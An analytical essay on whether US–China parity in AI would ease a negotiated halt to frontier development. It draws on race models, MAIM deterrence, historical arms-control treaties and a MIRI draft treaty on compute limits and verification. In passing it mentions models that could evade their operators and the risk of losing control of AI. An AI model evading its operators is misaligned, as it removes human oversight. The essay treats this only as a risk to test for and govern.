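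In the same model, equal rivals compete fiercely but also have a strong shared interest in a truce. Together they waste 50 competing for a prize of 100, which they would save by splitting the prize without a contest. If one side had a nine-to-one advantage, they would save only 18. The leader would also refuse an even split, because it could expect to keep 81 after its spending by competing, more than the 50 it would get from the split. At parity, each side can expect to keep only 25 by competing.

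Goldstein and Salib consider a harder case, in which a larger lead brings disproportionately larger rewards. Economists say that such races have momentum. A lead of 5% might be worth 5% of world output, for example, and a lead of 10% might be worth 20%. They argue that rivals who are level gain the least from moving one step ahead, and that the other side can cancel this gain by investing just as much.

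This reply is only partly convincing. Nobody can build a 10% lead without first having a 5% lead, so a government that plans ahead will value a small lead because it makes a larger one possible. If the rival does match every step, both waste their money, but neither can safely stop alone.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models danger separately from effort. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of an accident that would also hurt its rival.

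Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer or more dangerous than a gap. If hostility is moderate, or the follower has little chance of winning with its current technology, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If hostility is high and the follower's technology is already good enough to win, the follower risks deploying it early. The researchers compare this follower to a runner who is close enough to win by cutting a corner but not by running fairly. Once the follower catches up, it can be more careful, so the danger falls.

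In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, by contrast, a narrow margin is dangerous because the teams cannot wait and learn. Which result applies to AI depends partly on whether a few more months would teach a developer much about safety. A China that trails by six or seven months and fears American dominance looks more like the capable, frustrated follower than the hopeless one. If so, parity could make China more careful, but the paper does not model agreements, so it cannot show that parity would lead China to sign one.

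Stafford and colleagues also find that, in the safest equilibrium, lower hostility never increases the danger, however large the gap between leader and follower. They write that other countries could make some races safer by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull away, but that building trust may work better.

A country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability at the expense of safety, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). If Americans believe China has caught up when it is still months behind, they could therefore race as hard as they would at parity.

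### Keeping a bargain that both prefer

Two governments can prefer an agreement to a race and still end up racing, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states. If one side would later gain by breaking its promise, the other foresees this and refuses to rely on the promise. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this as a commitment problem in his work on why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off.

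In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this would happen in a race to AGI. In their model, two equal countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first.

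A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that the gain is 24. The table shows one country's payoff for a low and a high shared cost.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 74 | 50 |
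| 30 | Cautious | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 54 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when mutual caution would have given them 60. With a cost of 30, a country prefers to be cautious if it expects the other to be cautious. It still accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate, because being cautious alone would leave it with 6.

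Several writers think the competition leaves room for cooperation. Babic and Wong (2026) compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Their stag represents preventing dangerous mistakes and gaining from trade, which is a more modest goal than a halt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence and call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that governments want to race because they believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power, but that the same belief implies that racing risks a war between great powers and losing control of the AI.

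Whether parity makes a mutual halt easier to agree depends on how serious governments think the shared danger is. In the RAND model, the two countries are at parity throughout but can be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, so parity alone doesn't determine which.

If anything, parity makes cheating more tempting, because extra effort changes the odds most in an even contest. In the textbook contest above, a country that secretly doubles its effort against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67%. The same doubling would raise a leader's chance only from 90% to about 95%, and a follower's only from 10% to about 18%. The smaller the gap, the more each side would need to know about what the other was doing.

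An agreement is also easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant, which may be before most politicians see any need for one. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. Its arrival ends the game, so nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Suppose both countries choose a strategy and keep to it, with the lower shared cost from the table. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, caution can last as long as its ordinary returns exceed those of cheating by at least 0.7 points a round. At a 50% chance, they have to exceed them by at least 14 points.

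### What would a leader and a follower each want?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, examines how the gap between leader and follower affects each side's willingness to make a deal. In the paper's model, the leader shares some of its technology, and in return the follower stops pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give lasting advantages to whoever reached it first.

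In one example with high stakes, both sides accept the deal only if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to race because it might well win. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When the everyday benefits of AI research are lower, a follower that is far enough behind may stop competing even without a deal. When those benefits are too high, the two sides will not agree to a deal whatever the gap.

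A near-tie rules out this deal partly because the deal would require the follower to let the leader win. A mutual halt would not require that, so a follower that is almost level has less reason to refuse it. The finding that a leader loses interest in an agreement as its advantage grows is more relevant to a halt. It supports Goldstein and Salib's argument and suggests that widening the American lead would make Washington less willing to negotiate.

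But a leader also has more to offer. It could give the follower chips, technology or access to its models, which an equal would need less. Stafford and Trager explain that simple payments would fail because a follower that takes a single payment can go on racing, while a leader that pays in instalments can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to catch up. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. A halt that kept the two countries level would likewise let either one resume the race if the other cheated, unless one of them built up much more compute during the halt.

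Governments will also look at which way the gap is moving. A follower that expects to catch up next year has little reason to accept second place today, while a leader that expects to lose its advantage may want a halt before that happens. If the gap seems to be growing, as it did in the autumn of 2026, the follower might welcome anything that stops the leader, while the leader might see no need to stop. A halt is therefore easier to agree when the two countries are level with no clear trend than when one is overtaking the other.

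At parity, the two governments would not have to argue over whether each country should stay at its own current level or both should stop at a common ceiling, because the two rules would have the same effect. If they had agreed to halt in November 2026, with Chinese models six to seven months behind, the choice would have mattered. Under the first rule, China would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. Under a common ceiling set at the American level, Chinese companies could catch up before stopping, partly by distilling existing American models, and the United States would lose its lead.

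### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival kept control of the system, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each side knows the other would do this, neither dares to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

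Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They say armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They believe MAIM is already the default and could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. They do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, but they think the threat of attack would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that could show its work was harmless would be less likely to be attacked.

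MAIM doesn't require parity in AI. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to disrupt it. A country with weaker models could meet both conditions, and it has the stronger motive to disrupt its rival, because the leader's project threatens to dominate it. Goldstein and Salib add that a country falling behind in the race may see a preventive attack as its last chance. Parity would weaken that motive because neither country would be so far behind.

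A large gap could still undermine the standoff. If the leader's AI became very good at defending computer networks, the follower might no longer be able to interfere quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which regards deterrence as promising because it slows both sides, warns that if projects became too hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. So MAIM depends on both countries remaining vulnerable, and rough parity may help keep them so.

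The historical examples are only loosely comparable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These show that states will sabotage a dangerous project, but none involved two nuclear powers each holding back because it feared sabotage by the other. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Goldstein and Salib note that it is hotly contested whether a trailing country could disable the leading country's AI without starting a war.

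Another weakness of MAIM as a way to reach a halt is that it deters only projects that a rival finds threatening enough to attack. Companies in both countries could keep improving their models in small steps without ever giving the other side a clear moment to act.

### Safety measures in parallel

A less drastic alternative is for each country to make its own AI safer because it sees the risks as a threat to its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment after the two presidents met in Beijing. He thinks binding agreements with real force would be a bonus but are probably out of reach for now.

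Officials and researchers would meet to compare ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. The United States has done more of this research, while China has more experience requiring companies to register and test their models. Some of what each side shared might also help the other build stronger systems. Sheehan would accept that if the gain in safety was large enough relative to the gain in capability, and gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

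The meetings would also show each side how well the other understood the risks. Sheehan thinks detailed conversations reveal whether officials have thought seriously about a danger, though he does not expect either government to take the other at its word. Without such conversations, he thinks each side will assume the other is being reckless. In the RAND model's terms, this could help two countries in a trust dilemma expect caution from each other. It could not get them out of a prisoner's dilemma, where each would accelerate even if it expected the other to be careful.

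Sheehan opposes using the talks to trade Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls. If that were all Chinese officials wanted, he writes, the Americans should walk away. He argues that safety takes sustained effort, and a government that agreed to it only as a concession would not make that effort. His position would rule out one of the main things a stronger United States could offer in exchange for a halt.

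Parallel measures do not depend on parity. A country two years behind can still benefit from better tests, and the leader benefits when the follower avoids an accident that crosses borders. Parity would make the exchange more urgent, because both countries would be building systems capable of causing such accidents. But the approach works for measures each country would want anyway, and a halt is usually not one of them. A government would stop on its own only if it thought its next model was too dangerous to build, even though its rival might build one. Sheehan concedes that the parallel approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

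## Did past arms control depend on parity?

Rivals have agreed to limit arms both when they were evenly matched and when one was far ahead, so past agreements did not depend on parity. If the bargaining argument is right, a country well ahead will refuse to stop, and a deal becomes possible as its rival catches up. The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the missile agreements of 1972 roughly fit that pattern, but the test ban of 1963 and the naval treaty of 1922 do not.

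In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue instead that agreements fail mainly because monitoring good enough to catch cheating can also expose a country to attack.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised against relying on inspectors to police national atomic programmes. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, it proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs require. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the authority was also meant to lead the world in atomic research, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose is similar in this respect.

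Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added automatic penalties that no country could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one. So the Soviet Union would have had to stop first, while the United States kept its monopoly.

The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

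The Baruch Plan's failure fits the claim that a large gap prevents agreement, but the United States, which was ahead, proposed the deal and the Soviet Union rejected it. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and could expect to catch up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, fairer terms would not have produced an agreement.

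### The test ban of 1963 and the freeze of 1964

In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the two countries still signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Less than a year earlier, the Cuban missile crisis had shown both of them the danger of an unrestrained arms race.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on underground tests. Seismic instruments sometimes could not distinguish these tests from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet Union, which had long feared that inspectors would spy, accepted inspections in principle but wanted fewer of them. The treaty left underground tests out, and both countries then carried out more of them.

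American superiority therefore did not prevent an agreement, though the agreement required little of either side. The United States asked for more in 1964, when it proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The Soviet Union rejected the necessary inspections. It also objected that a freeze would leave it with fewer weapons than the United States, as the bargaining argument would lead us to expect from a country that is behind and catching up.

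### SALT I, 1972

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. On 26 May 1972 they signed two agreements. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles and had no end date.

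The Interim Agreement gave the two countries unequal numbers, as the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* and the figures of the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* show:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
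| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Under the 1972 SALT I interim agreement, the Soviet Union started with 38% more launchers than the United States, counting those under construction. Either country could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers. The agreement did not cover multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases or technology in general. According to an article in the Congressional Record (1972), the Nixon administration thought American leads in these areas made up for the Soviet lead in launchers.

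Soviet negotiators thought the numbers still favoured the Americans. They pointed to the submarines of America's NATO allies and to American submarine bases abroad, and said the higher Soviet limit "only partially compensates" for these. The United States rejected this argument, and both countries signed without ever agreeing on what would count as equal.

Washington accepted fewer launchers partly because the Soviet lead was likely to grow without an agreement. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years. The United States could not have launched a new type of submarine before 1978 or 1979. In a message in the U.S. State Department's records, the White House argued that the agreement gave the Soviets nothing they could not have built without it. Nixon's staff were defending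 their own agreement, but its limit of 62 submarines was well below the projected 80 to 85.

The Soviet Union gained limits on American missile defences. It proposed an agreement on defences alone in December 1970, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, but Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting Soviet missiles at the same time. Each country thus gave up some of what it was better placed to build. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for several reasons, including stability and advantage over the Soviet Union.

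Each country checked the other without inspections, using "national technical means" (mainly satellites). Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but allowed each country to modernise the missiles in them. Both then fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, so the number of warheads kept growing. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 launchers each, and to one site from 1974. It lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

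### The demand for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, objected to the unequal launcher numbers and proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes him asking the Senate "what is wrong with parity" and argues that the amendment also gave him grounds to criticise whatever came next. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*), and Congress approved the Interim Agreement later that month.

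Jackson did not accept that better technology could make up for fewer launchers in a permanent treaty. "You cannot freeze technology," he said. A lead in accuracy or warheads might disappear, but the launcher limits would remain.

His demand shaped the next round of talks. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The two countries did not turn these ceilings into a treaty, SALT II, until 1979.

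The Senate never approved SALT II, even though the treaty set equal limits. Senators argued over whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the chance of ratification. Both countries still said they would keep to the limits, and the United States did not renounce them until 1986, according to the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The earlier Interim Agreement, which set unequal limits, had won approval within about four months.

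### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits on its members' battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. The members also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

Japan accepted a lower limit on its fleet partly because it could not have won a shipbuilding race against American industry. It also got the United States and Britain to promise not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer near home.

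Spies and newspapers were enough to verify compliance with the limits on large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty believed that it would soon hear about any new battleship and that only small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding back competition in large warships for over a decade, although countries continued to arm in other ways.

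Japanese nationalists resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany, but the unequal ratio may also have made the treaty end sooner, even though it had not prevented agreement.

These cases suggest that governments care less about the present gap than about what would happen without a deal. Japan in 1922 and the United States in 1972 accepted lower limits than their rivals because they risked falling further behind in a race. Stalin refused to halt the Soviet bomb program in 1946 because he expected to catch up.

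### Why monitoring can prevent agreement

Coe and Vaynman ask why two countries that both spend heavily on arms rarely agree to spend less, when they could usually save money this way and keep the same balance of power. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted.

However, inspectors may learn too much. A visit to confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons might also show how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

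A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a country gains g if it cheats without detection and loses l if its rival catches it. Cheating does not pay if the probability of detection is greater than

g / (g + l).

If the gain is 60 and the loss is 40, monitoring has to catch cheating more than 60% of the time. If inspections reliable enough to catch more than 50% of cheating would make an attack attractive, no level of inspection would work. If inspectors could reach 70% before an attack became attractive, a detection rate between 60% and 70% would work. And if satellites and spies could already catch more than 60%, the countries would not need inspections.

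This trade-off explains why the interwar powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to help defend it.

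Iraq before the 2003 war is a more extreme example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his bodyguards, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s show how a change in monitoring can make agreement possible. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites. From 1980 to 1983 the United States demanded inspections of any site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have visited even a Kellogg's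 cereal plant.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated missiles such as the SS-20 and included inspections. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory that could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 inside its canister without revealing other details of the missile.

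### Does monitoring predict the cases better than parity?

The table compares both explanations with what happened. The judgements about monitoring follow Coe and Vaynman for the cases they discuss. The judgement about the Baruch Plan is an extension of their reasoning.

| Proposed limit | Balance of forces | Could each side check safely? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | unequal | yes, through spies and the press | agreement |
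| Armies and aircraft, between the wars | varied | no | no agreement |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | probably not | no agreement |
| Tests above ground, under water and in space, 1963 | United States far ahead | yes, from outside | agreement |
| Underground tests, 1963 | United States far ahead | no | no agreement |
| Freeze, 1964 | United States ahead | no | no agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | rough parity | yes, by satellite | agreement |
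| SALT II, 1979 | rough parity | disputed | signed but not ratified |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | rough parity | no | no agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | rough parity | yes, with new methods | agreement |

Monitoring fits every case in the table. Parity does not explain the agreements of 1922 and 1963 or the failure of 1980–83, and it cannot explain why countries accepted limits on some weapons while rejecting them on others at the same time.

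This overstates the success of Coe and Vaynman's theory, because they already knew how each case had turned out when they judged how dangerous inspections had seemed. Some cases also have other explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks, and his government overruled generals who opposed inspections. That change could explain the INF Treaty just as well as the sensor does.

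The comparison between the freeze of 1964 and SALT I is weaker still. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to satellites. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, but they had to improve before officials would rely on them to check a treaty. Over the same years, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based missiles. Because monitoring improved as the two sides moved closer to parity, this pair of cases can't show which mattered more.

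The theory also does little to explain why agreements end. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty while spies could still count battleships, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty while satellites could still check compliance.

Shared interests against other countries may also have mattered. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Two countries can have that interest even when one is well ahead of the other.

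### What carries over to AI

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. SALT negotiators limited missile silos because satellites could see the silos but not the missiles inside. A model's capabilities are even harder to count than missiles, so negotiators on AI could likewise limit chips or data centres.

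After 1972, countries added warheads to a fixed number of launchers, which shows the weakness of limiting launchers alone. AI companies could similarly build more capable models with a fixed number of chips. Because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, a limit on compute alone would probably lose its effect much faster than the launcher limits did.

AI also resembles aircraft between the wars in having both civilian and military uses. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have solved their problem by banning all motor vehicles, because inspectors would then not have had to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. The economic cost would have been enormous. Similarly, if all frontier training were halted, inspectors would not need to know what a new model was for, but both countries would give up the civilian benefits of new models.

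Apart from any effect on bargaining, parity might make AI developers more willing to accept close inspection, because they would probably have less to learn from each other. In 1951 the CIA assessed what each superpower would learn from inspections, and concluded that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research because it knew little about the American programme. A leader in AI would likewise risk revealing its methods to a follower's inspectors.

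But parity in AI has been much less stable than parity in missiles. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and analysts could predict the number of Soviet submarines years ahead because they could watch them being built. Rankings of AI models have changed within two months, and China's lag has repeatedly widened and narrowed. If an AI agreement required the two countries to be exactly level, they might no longer be level by the time they signed.

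Most of the agreements also capped forces without stopping research. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) records that the treaty barred the two countries from developing or testing mobile land-based defences, or interceptors with several independently guided warheads, but let them test other systems at agreed ranges. The test ban of 1963 also restricted one stage of development, but both countries kept designing warheads and tested them underground. A halt to frontier AI would restrict development much more broadly. Of the proposals discussed here, only the Baruch Plan tried to control a whole field of technology, including its civilian uses.

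## Could a mutual halt be balanced and verified?

Inspectors could probably verify a mutual halt to large training runs, at least for a few years. Balancing it would be harder, because the two countries have similar models but, on the estimate discussed earlier, Chinese developers have only about a sixteenth of their American rivals' compute. Rules that look equal could therefore hurt one country far more than the other.

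### What counts as an equal halt?

Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute and China has 1. The table compares three rules, each of which treats the two countries alike in some way.

| Rule | United States keeps | China keeps | United States gives up | China gives up | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves its compute | 8 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 16 to 1 |
| Common cap of 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 94% | 0% | 1 to 1 |
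| Each gives up half a unit | 15.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 50% | 31 to 1 |

If both countries halve their compute, the ratio between them stays the same. A common cap of one unit would cut US compute by fifteen-sixteenths and leave China's unchanged. That would remove the whole American advantage in compute, equivalent to 13 months on the earlier estimate. Washington would presumably call the proportional cut fair, while Beijing would presumably say that of the common cap.

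Before the official talks of September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster demanded in a post that any rules be "equally effective" against American companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Either government could claim that its preferred rule met this demand.

The two governments would also have to agree on the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, so the five American companies had about 14 times as much. Counting by location gives a much smaller ratio. In May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%, a ratio of five to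 one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by electrical power.

A ban on large training runs avoids part of this problem, because it limits the size of each run rather than a country's total compute. Both countries could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. But the United States could run about 16 times as many copies as China, and could restart large training runs faster.

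Using all its chips, America could finish in one week a training run that would take all of China's chips 16 weeks. China might therefore have only days to respond to an American breakout, while America would have months to respond to a Chinese one. The real difference would probably be smaller, because building a frontier model also takes data, experiments and staff. But each country could switch chips from running existing models to training new ones, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute is probably outside the frontier developers. A halt that restricted only those developers would therefore leave much of each country's capacity for breakout unrestricted.

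### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed proposal for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

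The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave runs below 10²² unregulated. For runs between those limits, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The draft would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations.

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, three times the proposed maximum. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 66 times the maximum. Companies in both countries would therefore have to keep new training runs well below the size of those they have already completed.

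These limits would be the same for both countries but would preserve the American lead. American companies would keep their better models and much larger stock of chips. Chinese companies could not easily catch up through further training, because American inspectors could refuse to approve it. Beijing might object for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the freeze proposed in 1964.

The draft would also place most AI chips under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. A joint technical body would have to approve transfers, and monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The two governments could also limit yearly chip production to stop anyone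 building up capacity for a breakout.

Better methods can substitute for compute, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting research too. The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and protect whistleblowers.

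Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Tracking those 5,000 might be feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and governments would be restricting what many of them may study and publish. The nearest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

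The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the halt, and either could veto its decisions. Equal votes would give China more influence than its share of compute alone would. The council would also need consensus to approve inspections of suspicious sites, so as drafted either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and blocking an inspection would itself arouse suspicion.

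A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This rule would prevent breakout if everyone obeyed it. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to obey, so its rivals would need a way to stop it quickly.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each country could have switches that permanently shut down the other's clusters, chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences, or both countries could keep important chips in third countries. Such measures could make up for unequal compute if they covered more American chips than Chinese ones. But a shutdown switch would give a foreign government power over services that people and businesses depend on.

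### What would happen to countries that refused?

An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough for a halt lasting decades, even if the two countries were at parity. Scher and colleagues think that, without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Under the draft, countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force to disable AI hardware. The same measures would apply to members that cheated and countries that withdrew.

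Members would promise in advance not to treat such attacks as acts of aggression and not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own data centres. Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend on much the same threat as mutual assured AI malfunction, with the same danger of escalation. The two countries acting together could probably achieve a great deal against a smaller country with chip restrictions and sanctions alone.

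### Waiting until the danger is near

The idea of a common cap is older than R1. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found that treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than legislation does.

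Some advocates prefer a treaty that would limit AI only when models came too close to causing global threats. A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post cited R1 as proof that Chinese companies were close behind American ones, and called on Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to sign such a treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge when models had come too close. Governments would enforce the limits by controlling compute on equal terms, replacing the current American export controls.

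Neither country would have to give up anything when it signed, and people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive could support the same text. Parity would also help this treaty more than it helps the MIRI draft, because a limit on capability, like the common ceiling discussed earlier, makes the leader wait for the follower. At exact parity, the United States would have no lead to lose.

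Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If the institutes noticed too late, governments would have to prevent new training and also control how people used the dangerous model, which is more intrusive than only preventing training. They would also have more chips to find by then. Another reason for doubt is that, in Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when a conditional treaty would start to bind.

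The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as dangerous. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from the Chinese broadcaster's post, and expanding it later. It argues that a shared interest in keeping control of AI is enough, even without trust.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes less than either treaty would require. Officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If research crossed one of those thresholds, companies would move staff and compute to safety work and practical applications. IFP also recommends using the official US–China dialogue to develop common guidelines. In the same dialogue, the two countries would discuss which verification technologies each would use and whether they would check each other or rely on a third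 party.

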